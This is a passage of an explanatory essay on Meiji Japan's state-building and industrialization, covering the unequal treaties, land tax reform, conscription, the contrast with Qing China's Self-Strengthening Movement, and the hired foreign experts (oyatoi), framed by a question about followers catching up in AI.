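# Meiji Japan's industrialization, its defeat of Russia in 1905, and whether followers can catch up in AI

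## The threat Japan faced from 1853 to 1868

The Meiji period, the reign of the Emperor Meiji, ran from 1868 to 1912. At its start Japan was a farming country of about 30 million people, bound by treaties it had signed because it could not fight the navies that backed them. In 1905 it won a war against Russia, a European great power. Between 1868 and 1905, its government created a national tax and a conscript army, hired foreign engineers and teachers, paid for translations of technical books, built arsenals and bought a battle fleet in Europe. Economic historians treat Japan as a classic case of a follower (a country or company that trails in a technology and tries to catch up) gaining on the leaders. Countries and companies that trail in artificial intelligence (AI) are now attempting something similar, so the Japanese case is also relevant to them.

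Before 1868 the Tokugawa shogunate, a military government under a hereditary shogun, ruled Japan from Edo, now Tokyo. Under it, some 300 lords governed and taxed their own territories, called domains. The emperor lived in Kyoto and had no political power. From the 1630s the shogunate forbade Japanese to leave the country and admitted no Westerners except the Dutch, who traded from Deshima, an island in Nagasaki harbour.

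### News of the Opium War

Britain defeated Qing China in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842. The peace treaty opened five Chinese ports and gave Hong Kong to Britain. Officials in Edo followed the war through the Dutch, who had reported regularly on world events since 1641 and began adding a special report on the war in 1840.

The reports seem to have changed policy quickly. *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun* (Matsukata, 2011) gives the dates. An 1825 order told coastal officials to drive off foreign ships by force. On 20 July 1842, the new head of the Dutch post passed on news that Britain planned to send ships to force open Japan's ports once it was done with China. On 28 August, less than six weeks later, the shogunate withdrew the order and told officials to supply foreign ships with firewood and water. Little evidence survives of how the councillors reached this decision,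 but the timing supports the inference that the news prompted it.

The shogunate would provide supplies but nothing more. In 1844 King Willem II of the Netherlands wrote to warn that Japan might suffer the same calamity as China, and advised trade as the way to keep the peace. The shogunate replied that ancestral law forbade such a correspondence and asked for no more letters. Matsukata, working from Dutch archives, doubts that the king much wanted Japan to take his advice. She reads the letter as a way for the Dutch to find out whether they still had their monopoly on Western trade with Japan, and thinks the refusal reassured them.

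Outside the government, scholars copied accounts of the war by hand and passed them round. Masuda (1979), in *The Eastern Spread of Western Learning and Conditions in China*, traces several of these books, including a short history finished in 1843 by a student at the shogunate's own academy in Edo, who wrote as Chikudō. The next year the military thinker Sakuma Shōzan added a note that put military preparation and knowledge of the foreigners above everything else. The shogunate shared these fears but banned the book from print. According to *Lessons from the War Next Door*, a chapter of MIT Visualizing Cultures' *The Opium War in Japanese Eyes* (2010), it suppressed such books because they also described corrupt Qing officials and loyal local heroes, and a Japanese reader could easily see the shogunate in the officials.

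### Perry and the treaties

Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived at Uraga, at the entrance to Edo Bay, in July 1853 with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. According to the National Diet Library's *Opening of Japan and Japan-Netherlands Relations*, the head of the Dutch post had warned the shogunate in 1852 that he was coming, and the shogunate had done nothing in particular about it.

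Japan had spent half a century on coastal defence. Saito (2011), in *The Economic History of the Restoration Period, 1853-1885*, counts about 600 forts along the coast, the oldest being earth mounds with wooden cannon. The fort that faced Perry had 99 guns, but most were short mortars, while his ships carried high-powered shell guns. The shogunate asked for a year's delay. Perry came back early in 1854 with a larger squadron, and the shogunate signed a treaty that let American ships take on supplies at Shimoda and Hakodate and protected shipwrecked sailors.

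That treaty gave no right to trade. Japan granted that right four years later, again partly because of news from China. A second war between Britain and China began in October 1856, and British forces burned the market district of Canton. According to the shogunate papers that Masuda follows, the head of the Dutch post told officials in Nagasaki that a trivial incident had led to the burning, and that the shogunate's condescending and slow treatment of foreigners invited a similar attack. Hotta Masayoshi, the councillor in charge of foreign affairs, circulated the report early in 1857 with a note that the old methods would have to change. That year Townsend Harris, the first American consul, got the audience with the shogun that he had been pressing for. He then went through a draft treaty with two Japanese negotiators in thirteen meetings. They signed it in July 1858, and the Netherlands,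 Russia, Britain and France soon got similar treaties.

Historians call the agreements of the 1850s and 1860s the unequal treaties because they limited Japan's tariffs and put foreigners in Japan under their own consuls' courts. A Briton who committed a crime in Yokohama was tried by a British consul. A Dutch agreement of 1857 had allowed a duty of 35 percent on private goods, but after a convention of 1866 the duty on most imports was 5 percent. Japan did not recover full control of its tariffs until 1911.

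Scholars disagree about how much damage this did. Saito holds that the 5 percent ceiling deprived the later Meiji government of revenue and of a means of influencing the whole economy. The economic historian Shinya Sugiyama, whom he quotes, thinks the treaty ports also protected Japan by making it harder for Western firms to enter the domestic market. The two positions are compatible, since Saito also accepts that the arrangement discouraged foreign investment in Japanese industry and left domestic trade largely to Japanese merchants.

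The immediate harm came through the currency. The treaties obliged Japan to exchange foreign and Japanese coins weight for weight. One measure of gold was worth about five of silver inside Japan and about fifteen abroad, so a foreign merchant could bring in five measures of silver, leave with one of gold and sell it for fifteen. The shogunate tried to close the gap with a new silver coin in 1859, but the foreign representatives blocked it. Reminting the gold coins in February 1860 curbed the outflow of gold. Four months later the shogunate cut the gold content of its coinage much further and used the profit to pay for rearmament. This fed inflation, and by 1869 prices in the regions that used gold had risen about fivefold. Riots and peasant uprisings multiplied in the same decade, and Saito attributes at least part of the increase to rising prices.

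### Kagoshima, Shimonoseki and the end of the shogunate

Many samurai, the hereditary warrior class, blamed the shogunate for the treaties. A movement to "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians" formed around the court in Kyoto, and in 1863 the court ordered the expulsion of foreigners. Chōshū, a domain at the western end of the main island, obeyed and fired on foreign ships in the strait of Shimonoseki. Satsuma, a domain in the far south, was already in a dispute with Britain because its men had killed a British merchant who tried to cross their regent's procession, and it had not met Britain's demands for redress.

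In August 1863 a British squadron bombarded Kagoshima, Satsuma's chief town. In September 1864 British, French, Dutch and American ships bombarded Chōshū's batteries at Shimonoseki. In these attacks, samurai of both domains saw directly for the first time how far their guns lagged behind Western ones. Satsuma came to terms with Britain and began to buy ships and weapons through British merchants. The shogunate tried to keep arms from Chōshū, so in 1865 Chōshū bought several thousand rifles through a British trader in Nagasaki, with Satsuma lending its name to the order. Hatred of the treaties persisted, but the leaders of both domains had concluded that they would have to arm and trade first. The activist Sakamoto Ryōma went to see the shogunate's naval reformer Katsu Kaishū, meaning to kill him, but was persuaded of the same view in that one conversation and left as his follower.

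Satsuma and Chōshū, formerly rivals, allied in 1866, and that summer Chōshū beat back an army sent by the shogunate. The last shogun, Tokugawa Yoshinobu, handed back his governing powers late in 1867. On 3 January 1868 the allied domains proclaimed the return of rule to the emperor, then fifteen years old, in what is known as the Meiji Restoration. By the middle of 1869 they had won the civil war that followed. The victors had attacked the shogunate for giving way to foreigners, but once in office they kept the treaties and began learning from the countries that had imposed them.

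### "Rich country, strong army"

Their strategy is called defensive industrialization, which means industrializing mainly to avoid being conquered or controlled by stronger states. They called it *fukoku kyōhei*, "rich country, strong army", an expression from ancient China that reformers in the domains had used before 1868. The two goals were linked. According to Saito, Japanese who had read Dutch works on gunnery and shipbuilding came to see that industry lay behind the West's military superiority. An army that bought all its rifles abroad depended on foreign sellers and on the money to pay them.

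At first the "country" in the slogan meant the domain, since nobody yet expected the domains to disappear. Foreign pressure changed that too. Negotiators blamed the confusion over the treaties on Japan's lack of a single sovereign government, and by the late 1860s even lords outside the shogun's inner circle were openly debating how to reform the state.

The definition includes the word "mainly" for two reasons. First, fear of the West explains the government's actions better than it explains economic growth, which recent scholarship dates from the 1820s and 1830s, well before Perry. Once the ports opened, raw silk exports from the villages drove much of that growth. Second, policy did not stay defensive. *Throwing Off Asia I* (Dower, 2008) describes how the belief that "the Strong eat up the Weak" became the rationale for a military able to fight overseas, which Japan later used in China,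 Korea and Taiwan.

### What the new government inherited

The Restoration's leaders took over a country that was poorer than Britain or the United States but already had schools, highways and domestic trade. Domains ran schools for samurai, and some of these schools printed or collected books about the Opium War for their students. Small private schools taught many commoners to read, write and calculate. Highways linked the provinces to Edo, the shogun's capital, and were busy because lords had to spend part of their time in the city. Domains shipped their tax rice to Osaka for sale. Coastal shipping on the Japan Sea side grew in the first half of the nineteenth century, and local owners took a larger share of it. Japan had once imported silk from China but was producing its own before 1859, and Saito argues that without silk, Meiji trade deficits would have been prohibitive.

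Japan's most useful inheritance may have been people who had already run small governments. Samurai families made up 5 or 6 percent of the population, and in two centuries of peace many of the men had become administrators. Some had managed paper money. In 1858 the domain of Fukui issued notes to buy raw silk and other local goods, sold them in Nagasaki, and made a profit of as much as 50,000 *ryō*, a gold unit. Yuri Kimimasa, who devised the scheme, took charge of the new national government's finances in 1868. He tried the same approach nationally, issuing some 50 million *ryō* in notes, but it failed, and he lost the post in 1870. His successor, Ōkuma Shigenobu, came from another domain that had issued notes successfully.

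Japan's weak point was revenue. Chōshū had flourishing cotton, wax and salt industries in the 1840s, yet by one estimate that Saito cites, it drew 97 percent of its income from agriculture. The shogunate levied no excise duties either. Rearmament after 1853 cost both more than rice taxes could cover, and the new government had to rebuild taxation and the army almost at once.

### Three terms for know-how

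Japan could buy weapons within a few months, but learning to use and make them took longer, and how much longer depended on the kind of knowledge each task required.

Codified knowledge is know-how written down so that people can learn it without meeting its author, as in the textbooks of Dutch military academies. Japan imported many of these textbooks in the 1850s. In 1856 the shogunate founded the Bureau for the Inspection of Barbarian Books in Edo to study and translate Western works. The bureau was one of the forerunners of the University of Tokyo.

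Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by practice or from someone who has it, such as how to handle a steam warship under way. The shogunate ordered a steam warship from the Netherlands after Perry's first visit. In 1854 the Dutch ship *Soembing* came to Nagasaki, and her captain trained Japanese crews for three months. The Dutch gave the ship to the shogunate the next year, and 22 Dutch naval men stayed to teach at a naval school. A second group replaced them, and the school lasted until 1859.

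A follower also needs absorptive capacity, meaning the schooling, skills and institutions that let it use knowledge from abroad. By the 1850s the Netherlands was a minor power next to Britain or France. But generations of Japanese physicians and scholars had learned Dutch, so it was still the most convenient language for acquiring military knowledge, according to the National Diet Library.

In 1872 Ōkubo Toshimichi of Satsuma, one of the Restoration's leaders, wrote home from England, estimating that Britain was fifty years ahead of Japan. In discussions of catching up, this is called the lag, the time between a leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching it. Saito reads the remark as optimism that Japan could close the gap.

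### Main events, 1853 to 1905

- 1853: Perry's squadron arrives at Uraga.
- 1854: Japan opens two ports to American ships.
- 1858: Japan signs commercial treaties with five Western powers; trade begins the next year.
- 1863 and 1864: Western warships bombard Kagoshima and Shimonoseki.
- 1866: A convention lowers most import duties to 5 percent; Satsuma and Chōshū become allies.
- 1868: The Meiji Restoration ends the shogunate.
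- 1871: The government replaces the domains with prefectures and sends a mission under Iwakura Tomomi to America and Europe.
- 1873: Land tax reform and conscription begin.
- 1877: The new army defeats a samurai rebellion in Satsuma.
- 1889: The emperor grants a constitution.
- 1894 to 1895: Japan defeats China and takes Taiwan; Russia, Germany and France make it give back the Liaodong peninsula.
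- 1902: Japan and Britain sign an alliance.
- February 1904: War with Russia begins.
- May 1905: The Japanese navy destroys Russia's Baltic Fleet at Tsushima.
- September 1905: The Treaty of Portsmouth ends the war.

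## How Japan rebuilt its state, and why Qing China did not

The government that took office in 1868 had neither a national treasury nor a national army. The shogun had directly ruled only about 15 percent of the country, according to *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018). He could not tax the other domains, which kept their own soldiers. In China, the Qing dynasty had been in power since 1644 and governed some 14 million square kilometres through a single bureaucracy that chose its officials by examination. Yet within ten years Japan had one army and one tax system, while China's provinces had gained control of troops and taxes that once belonged to the central government.

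### From domains to prefectures

The new leaders first had to settle a quarrel over who was in charge. In April 1868 the emperor proclaimed the Charter Oath, five short articles that included a promise to seek knowledge throughout the world. According to Haym and Motin's *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025), the ceremony settled the quarrel by binding the senior councillors, who had headed the departments until then, to the emperor's will. Power passed to the men closest to him: Ōkubo Toshimichi, Kido Takayoshi of Chōshū and the court noble Iwakura Tomomi.

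In 1869 the lords handed the registers of their land and people to the emperor and became officials of the new government. Two years later the government replaced the roughly 260 domains with prefectures. The lords lost their territories, armies and taxes, but received government bonds to make up for the lost income (Nakabayashi 2008, *Rise of the Japanese fiscal state*). The government also took over the domains' expenses, including samurai stipends. Banno and Ohno (2010), in *The Flexible Structure of Politics in Meiji Japan*, mention that some accounts treat the abolition as a second military coup, after the overthrow of the shogunate. No lord went to war over the abolition, probably in part because of the bonds.

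### A tax on the value of land

The old land tax was stable but hard to raise. Villages collected it, mostly in rice, and the shogunate kept too few officials in the countryside to know how much the fields yielded. Its crop registers dated mostly from the seventeenth century and hardly changed as harvests grew. As a result, by the early nineteenth century the shogunate was collecting less than 30 percent of the crop on its own lands, by Nakabayashi's estimate, although the official rate was near 35 percent.

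In 1872 the new government let farmers buy and sell farmland, a trade that the shogunate's courts had refused to enforce. The Land Tax Act of 1873 then made each registered farmer the full owner of his land, in return for a new tax. Prefectural officials calculated each plot's value from its estimated average yearly return and recorded it as the "land price". The owner owed 3 percent of this price every year, in cash. The price stayed fixed regardless of the plot's market value.

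To illustrate the tax with invented figures, suppose officials value a field at 100 yen. The field yields 4 *koku* of rice in a normal year, and rice sells at 3 yen a *koku*. A *koku* is about 180 litres, roughly what one person ate in a year.

| Situation | Tax owed | Rice the farmer must sell to pay it | Share of the harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax at 3 percent, normal year | 3.00 yen | 1.00 *koku* | 25 percent |
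| Tax at 2.5 percent, normal year | 2.50 yen | 0.83 *koku* | 21 percent |
| Tax at 2.5 percent, rice price doubles | 2.50 yen | 0.42 *koku* | 10 percent |
| Tax at 2.5 percent, harvest halves | 2.50 yen | 0.83 *koku* | 42 percent |

As long as the tax rate stayed the same, the treasury received the same sum every year, so ministers could plan a budget without knowing the harvest or the price of rice. Farmers now bore the risk of a poor harvest or a fall in the price. Under the shogunate, a village that lost much of its crop could ask for a temporary tax cut and usually got one.

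Many farmers had expected a lower land tax, because the new leaders had promised one while fighting the shogunate, and some revolted. The army put down the riots, but the government also conceded a cut in the rate from 3 to 2.5 percent. According to Haym and Motin, most landholders gained from the new system at the expense of small owners. The reform also weakened the village as a base for protest. Headmen had once apportioned the tax and often led resistance to it, but now each owner owed the state directly.

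By the mid-1870s, land tax revenue had probably recovered to its level under the shogunate, and all of it went to one government. In the 1880s that government still depended on land tax about as heavily as the shogunate had in the eighteenth century.

### Conscripts, stipends and the Satsuma Rebellion

Under the old order farmers paid taxes and samurai did the fighting. Conscription, which began in 1873, made farmers liable for military service as well. It followed the ideas of Ōmura Masujirō, a Chōshū reformer who had learned Western military practice from Dutch books and died in 1869. In 1873 and 1874 farmers rose in several places against conscription, the land tax and the new public schools. In some western prefectures, a rumour spread that the government was drawing people's blood and sending it down the new telegraph lines to foreigners, who drank it. Koyama and colleagues describe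 the suppression of these revolts as brutal.

Samurai lost more than any other group. Conscription took away their occupation, and the government cut their stipends in the early 1870s. In 1876 it converted the stipends into bonds and banned samurai from wearing swords. The conversion replaced an indefinite yearly payment with a debt that the government could eventually pay off. The bonds issued to lords and samurai also circulated, and Nakabayashi dates Japan's first real bond market from them.

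Many former samurai wanted a war abroad, which would have given them something to do. In 1873 the government's leaders disagreed over whether to invade Korea. Saigō Takamori of Satsuma, a hero of the civil war, wanted to invade. Ōkubo, who was from the same domain and had just returned from Europe, opposed him because he thought the Western powers might intervene. He also wanted the money for factories. Banno and Ohno write that "rich country" and "strong army" had become separate goals that competed for one budget. Saigō left the government, and other officials went with him.

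Samurai risings began the next year. The largest was the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, which Saigō led against the government he had helped found. The new conscript army defeated it, Saigō died, and no other samurai rising followed. The government seems to have been helped by its opponents' conflicting complaints. Farmers resented conscription, while samurai objected to farmers being allowed to serve as soldiers. The government could therefore deal with its opponents separately, paying off the lords in bonds, cutting the farmers' tax and using force against those who still resisted.

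### Inflation and the Matsukata deflation

The government paid for the war of 1877 largely by printing notes, and prices rose quickly. Because the land tax was based on a fixed land price, inflation amounted to a tax cut. A farmer whose rice doubled in price had to sell only half as much of it to pay his tax. The countryside prospered, but the government's main source of income lost real value.

Matsukata Masayoshi became finance minister soon after the political crisis of 1881, in which the government expelled Ōkuma Shigenobu for proposing an immediate parliament. He ran budget surpluses and used them to withdraw notes from circulation. Prices fell, which made the land tax heavier again without any change in the law. To pay it, the farmer in the example would have sold 0.42 *koku* before the deflation and 0.83 after it. Nakabayashi calls the effect on the rural economy disastrous, especially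 in eastern Japan. That region reeled silk for export, and Europe's economy turned down in the same year, 1882.

Economists judge the policy differently depending on which effects they count. Banno and Ohno credit Matsukata's reforms with creating the conditions for private firms to grow. Nakabayashi agrees that they stabilized the budget but doubts that they made the country better off, and he cites an older argument by Hugh Patrick that balancing the budget slowed growth. The benefit to the state is clearer. Matsukata founded the Bank of Japan in 1882 to issue the country's banknotes, and the bank began to exchange them for silver coin. The government could now sell bonds at home in a currency that people trusted.

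### Choosing and changing foreign models

Japan's leaders had seen in person many of the institutions they copied. The Iwakura Mission toured the United States and Europe from 1871 to 1873, visiting government offices and military sites as well as factories. In *The Learning Process for State Leaders and the Ministry of Industry*, Amatsu counts 48 senior leaders and officials on the mission, and about 100 people including their subordinates and accompanying students. Japan copied Western law and policing partly because it wanted to revise the unequal treaties, and for that it needed courts that foreign governments would accept.

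The government used different countries as models for different tasks. The army followed France, whose instructors had trained some of the shogunate's troops in 1866, and the navy followed Britain. Conscription drew on German practice. The first national school plan, in 1872, set up a centralized system of districts modeled on France's. The constitution of 1889 followed Prussia's, which left ministers answerable to the monarch.

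Several of these choices did not last. The National Bank Act of 1872 copied the American system, in which many private banks issued notes, and 153 such banks opened. Ten years later Matsukata, who preferred the British system, gave the issuing of notes to a single central bank. The army moved from French to German advisers in the 1880s. A civil code based on French law never came into force, and its 1898 replacement drew more on German law. Haym and Motin add that officials adapted what they copied to Japan's geography and society. Ohno (2018), in *The History of Japanese Economic Development*, traces this habit back to the arrival of Buddhism and Chinese systems of government, long before the Meiji period.

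The constitution also required both houses of the new parliament to approve the budget, but if they refused, the previous year's budget stayed in force. The opposition parties held the majority in the lower house, and they demanded a lower land tax because rich landowners supported them. But the constitution did not let them cut military spending without the cabinet's consent. Through the early 1890s neither side could get what it wanted.

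The war with China in 1894 and 1895 ended the deadlock, and parliament approved a large increase in military spending. The yen was falling along with the world price of silver, and renewed inflation again reduced the real value of the land tax. The Liberal Party, the largest in the opposition, then agreed to a tax increase if the cabinet would spend more on public works. Government investment outside the military rose sharply in the late 1890s. Nakabayashi sees this bargain as the point when Japan became able to raise taxes with taxpayers' consent.

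### Which reforms lenders noticed

*Institutions, Reforms, and Country Risk* (Sussman and Yafeh, 1998) tests whether Japan's risk premium, the extra interest that investors demand from a borrower they trust less, fell when the country carried out major reforms. It estimates the premium from the yields on Japanese government debt traded in London between 1870 and 1914.

The premium fell over the period as a whole, but it did not respond immediately to the founding of the central bank, the constitution or the first elections. Sussman and Yafeh found one institutional reform that clearly lowered it, the adoption of the gold standard in 1897, which fixed the value of the yen in gold. The alliance with Britain in 1902 and the victory over Russia in 1905 also helped Japan borrow more. They concluded that, at least in the short run, lenders responded to monetary rules they understood and to military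 success, though institutions might still matter in the long run.

It is less clear whether the land tax belongs on the list. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, report that investors responded to the land tax reform as well as to the gold standard, but Sussman and Yafeh's summary of their published version in 2000 mentions only the gold standard. The effect of the gold standard is also disputed. *Why did Countries Adopt the Gold Standard?* puts Sussman and Yafeh's estimate at about 2 percentage points of interest, retests it on a fuller set of Japanese debt, and concludes that the results call for a revised interpretation.

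Even if the original result holds, it reflects only the opinion of investors in London, who had few Japanese bonds to trade before 1898. Until then the government mostly avoided borrowing abroad, for fear that debt would make Japan dependent on the Western powers. Nakabayashi thinks that borrowing too early could have put the country at risk of colonization. The land tax allowed the government to wait, so it may have mattered a great deal even if it had little effect on the price of foreign loans.

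Japan's stronger state took time to produce modern industry. In 1883, fifteen years after the Restoration, about 80 percent of Japan's exports were still primary products, according to Juhász and colleagues, and income per head had grown by only 0.6 percent a year since 1870.

### Self-strengthening in China

China also had officials who wanted Western weapons and machines, and between 1861 and 1895 some of them carried out the Self-Strengthening Movement. They opened military and naval academies, mines, ironworks, telegraph and steamship companies, and foreign-language schools in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Their best-known projects were the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai, which had its own translation bureau, and the Fuzhou Shipyard.

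Provincial officials led much of this work because the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864) had forced the central government to rely on them. The rebels overran much of southern China, and to defeat them the court let provincial leaders raise their own armies and collect *lijin*, a tax on goods in transit. The armies were loyal to the men who raised them. After the war the court took back some of these powers, but the provinces kept a good deal of control over money and administration.

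The result was a half-decentralized state. Provinces could build an arsenal but needed Beijing's approval to set up new administrative bodies. Dependence on local financing arranged case by case weakened the Fuzhou Shipyard. Beijing also distrusted successful governors. In 1870 it asked one of them, Zeng Guofan, to investigate a massacre of Christians in Tianjin. When conservatives called him a traitor for appeasing the West, the court did not defend him.

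Reform also stayed narrow. China bought and built Western weapons but, unlike Japan, did not overhaul land ownership, schooling or the army as a whole. China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line at Wusong, near Shanghai, was dismantled in 1877 amid local unrest. The Empress Dowager Cixi, who dominated the court from the 1860s until her death in 1908, did not allow railway development until 1889.

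The difference between the two states was clearest in taxation. China collected about 30 million taels of silver in 1800 and little more in 1890, according to Kent Deng's figures, cited by Haym and Motin. The court feared that a higher land tax would start revolts and that local officials, whose salaries were so low that they lived on unofficial fees, would keep the money. When Beijing raised taxes after the Taiping Rebellion, provincial administrators gave informal reductions that cancelled out much of the increase. The court came to rely on customs duties, which were easier to collect centrally.

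### Old habits or a large country

Haym and Motin explain the difference by embeddedness, meaning how firmly a state's old practices are fixed in its institutions and in the minds of its elite. They start from neorealism, a theory of international relations which holds that states, like firms in a market, copy whatever makes their rivals strong, because those that don't may not survive. Haym and Motin add that copying takes longer in a state that has long been dominant than in one that has long been weak, because the dominant state's rulers can remember when the old ways worked and many of its officials have careers that depend on them.

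In their account, embeddedness affects reform through two other conditions. Leaders must be willing to reform, and the elite who carry out the reforms must agree with them. If either condition is missing, they expect weak reform, none at all, or collapse. Japan met both conditions. In China in the 1860s, officials generally believed the empire could defeat the Europeans if it really tried. By the time the court wanted thorough reform, the provincial elite no longer followed it.

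There is good evidence for the attitudes that Haym and Motin describe, but less that these attitudes were the main cause. Haym and Motin identify embeddedness partly by the resistance of leaders and elites to new practices, which is also what they want embeddedness to explain. They can avoid this circularity by looking only at how powerful a state used to be, but that leaves them with two cases, China and Japan, and short discussions of a few others.

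Their account also understates the conflict within Japan. Farmers and samurai resisted for years, and the leaders disagreed constantly. Banno and Ohno count four groups among the leaders after 1868. One wanted industry, one a war abroad, one a constitution and one an elected parliament. None was strong enough to govern alone, so they formed alliances that kept changing. Banno and Ohno attribute the lack of lasting hatred to a shared nationalism and to the trust that domains had built by trading and negotiating with each other before 1868. This needs some qualification, since Saigō died in a civil war and an assassin killed Ōkubo in 1878. But if they are broadly right, Japan's elite was cohesive mainly in agreeing that the country had to change, and it left much of the rest open.

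The rival explanation is that a country's size limits how much tax its ruler can collect. Sng and Moriguchi (2014) apply it to the period before 1850 in *Asia's Little Divergence*. A ruler can watch his officials less closely in a larger territory, so they can more easily extort money from taxpayers. To limit this, Sng and Moriguchi argue, the ruler of a large country has to keep taxes low and government small. The Japanese lords ruled small territories and could collect more. On this view, the Meiji government took over many effective tax systems at once when it abolished the domains.

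Koyama and colleagues use a mathematical model to extend the argument to the arrival of the Western powers. They treat a country as a line with a possible enemy at each end. A government's strength is greatest at its base and declines with distance. Having a government costs a fixed amount of money, and building strength costs an additional amount that rises with the square of that strength.

An invented example shows why a country's length matters. Suppose that defending the country takes a strength of 9 at a point one unit in from each end, and that strength falls by 1 for every unit of distance from the base. Each government pays the square of its strength at the base, plus a fixed cost of 20. In a country 10 units long, a base in the middle is 4 units from each point, so a single government needs a strength of 13 and pays 169 plus 20, or 189. Two governments, each with its base at one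 of the points, need a strength of only 9 each and pay 101 each, or 202 together, so one government is cheaper. In a country 40 units long, the central base is 19 units from each point, so a single government needs a strength of 28 and pays 804, while two governments still pay 202.

A large country with enemies on two sides has a reason to give power to its regions, while a smaller one has a reason to unite. Long distances also make it harder for a large state to push reforms through against resistance. China was a large country of this kind, with Britain and France on its coast and Russia on its land frontier. In 1858 it gave up territory to Russia to avoid fighting on both sides at once, and in 1874 its senior statesmen were still arguing over which frontier should come first. Japan's leaders did not face this choice, because the same national army and navy served every region.

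It is hard to decide between the two explanations from these cases alone. China was large and had long been dominant, while Japan was smaller and had long been weak, so both explanations predict the same outcome. The Ottoman Empire, which both also cover, doesn't settle the question because it too was large and had once been dominant. A better test would be a large country with no memory of dominance, or a small one that had long led its region.

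If attitudes were the main obstacle to reform in China, reform should have succeeded once they changed. In 1898 the Guangxu Emperor announced sweeping reforms on the advice of Kang Youwei, who admired the Meiji example. A conservative coup ended them the same year, which supports Haym and Motin's emphasis on attitudes. After foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900, however, Cixi herself called for reform. The court reorganized the army, sent students to Japan and promised a constitution. In 1909 it tried to bring provincial finances under its own officials, almost forty years after Japan had done so. The court still failed, and the provinces' control of money and troops explains this more easily than attachment to old ways does.

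China's size, on which the tax explanation rests, did not change between 1860 and 1900, so it cannot explain why the court refused for so long to try measures that it later adopted, such as railways. Some officials did want to develop the country. A review of Vries's book on the Japanese state, *Averting a Great Divergence*, gives the example of Li Hongzhang, a leading Self-Strengthener. But men like him lacked a government that could pay for their projects across the whole country and protect them from their opponents. The court's beliefs probably delayed China's development by several decades, and by the time they changed, the central government had already lost much of its power to the provinces. The court's late reforms included provincial assemblies, and when soldiers mutinied at Wuchang in 1911, these assemblies helped bring down the dynasty by declaring their provinces independent.

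## Foreign experts, students abroad and engineering schools

Within a few years of Perry's arrival, several domains built Western-style ships, all of which failed. One reason, according to Hashimoto's *Historical Essays on Japanese Technology* (2009), was that Japan could not yet make screws. Shipwrights used ordinary nails instead, so the wooden hulls worked loose and leaked in rough seas. A purchasing agent for the shogunate advised anyone buying a machine abroad to also bring back a "live machine", meaning a foreign instructor. The Meiji government followed this advice on a large scale, paying for it partly with the land tax.

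### The hired foreigners

The Japanese called these instructors *oyatoi*, or hired foreigners. They were engineers, teachers and advisers on fixed contracts. According to Juhász and colleagues, the government hired 2,400 of them, who worked a total of 9,506 person-years, or about four years each. They spent more than half of that time in schools or in the ministries that built railways, telegraphs, gasworks and water supply. Native English speakers accounted for 59 percent of the total, French and Belgians for 17 percent, and Germans for 13 percent.

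The total is less certain than these figures suggest. Uemura (2008), in *Salaries of Oyatoi (Japan's Foreign Employees) in Early Meiji*, merged two registers and found 2,690 foreigners up to 1890, including those at private firms. Only about 1,640 worked for ministries, prefectures or the armed forces. He warns that the registers miss many people after 1880. His figures are most useful for showing which nationalities did which work. Britons made up almost three quarters of the foreigners at the Ministry of Public Works, and Frenchmen 87 percent of those at the Army Ministry. Chinese employees mostly worked for private firms, for example in tea processing, and nearly all the Filipinos were sailors and stokers on ships that served the lighthouses.

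| Occupation (all nationalities, to 1890) | People | Average pay per month, yen |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | 992 | 119 |
| Teachers | 585 | 206 |
| Engineers | 380 | 310 |
| Office staff and advisers | 189 | 253 |
| Doctors | 55 | 345 |

Skilled workers were the largest group until about 1880, and engineers overtook them in 1883. Uemura tentatively suggests that Japan first needed people to install, run and repair imported machines. Once Japanese workers could do that, it needed engineers who could choose more advanced ones. The number of teachers also rose, but many taught languages, so he does not count the rise as evidence of technology transfer.

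A contract usually named a post, a monthly salary and a term of two or three years. Kanagawa Prefecture took on a French gaslight specialist for two years from November 1871, and the telegraph department employed a Briton for about six months in 1878. Foreigners in the ministries stayed 3.7 years on average, which suggests that many renewed their contracts. Those in private firms stayed only two years on average. Most employers probably paid in silver, which protected foreigners from the inflation of paper money after 1877 but not from the falling price of silver against gold.

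### What they cost

Foreign specialists' salaries took about 2 percent of all government spending in 1876, when Japan had more than 500 of these specialists. According to Juhász and colleagues, the salaries took up about half of the Education Ministry's budget and, in 1879, two thirds of the public works budget. At the imperial mint, the British engineer Thomas Kinder earned 1,045 yen a month, more than the 800 earned by Sanjō Sanetomi, the head of the government, as *Japan's Industrial Revolution* notes.

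Kinder was an extreme case, but ordinary foreign workers were also expensive. Uemura found that Western skilled workers earned between 6 and 13 times as much as a Tokyo stonemason. At a Norwegian textile company in the 1860s, British workers earned only about 1.5 times as much as their Norwegian colleagues. Every ministry therefore had a strong reason to replace its foreigners as soon as it could.

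### The Yokosuka dockyard

The shogunate founded the dockyard at Yokosuka, 60 kilometres south of Edo, in 1865 with French help. The shogunate's treasurer, Oguri Tadamasa, knew that the regime might fall. A colleague recalled him reasoning that the yard would at least leave something valuable to the next government, like a storehouse sold with a house. François-Léonce Verny, a 27-year-old French naval engineer, took charge and brought in 43 French staff, mostly from naval dockyards in France. They finished the first dock in 1867.

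Verny also had to find materials that a yard in France could have ordered. The dockyard's French doctor knew botany, so he selected timber. A French chemist found clay for bricks on the Izu peninsula. Verny wanted plant-based bitumen for waterproofing, and the shogunate sent an official, Masuda Tarokurō, to learn how to make it. Masuda learned quickly because he had already picked up some shipbuilding from Russian engineers who built a schooner in Japan after a shipwreck.

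Verny's plan gave the French control of spending and working methods. Japanese craftsmen had to follow French directions and were never to offer opinions. A French accountant checked even the purchases that Japanese officials made. The Meiji government kept the project but took joint control of the accounts and required Verny to consult Japanese officials before he bought anything. Spending fell, and some of the French resigned over their pay. Some Japanese craftsmen also left, having refused to let the French direct every detail of their work. When the Navy Ministry took over the yard in the early 1870s, its officials thought that five or six foreigners would be enough, instead of more than thirty. By 1876 the ministry had dismissed all the French staff, including Verny.

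Verny had always intended Japanese engineers to replace the French, and had planned a school inside the yard to train them. Only nine people applied for the first class, and its graduates became interpreters or managers instead of naval engineers. The new government closed the school to save money, then reopened it in 1870 because two leading politicians, Itō Hirobumi and Ōkuma Shigenobu, insisted that Japan needed one.

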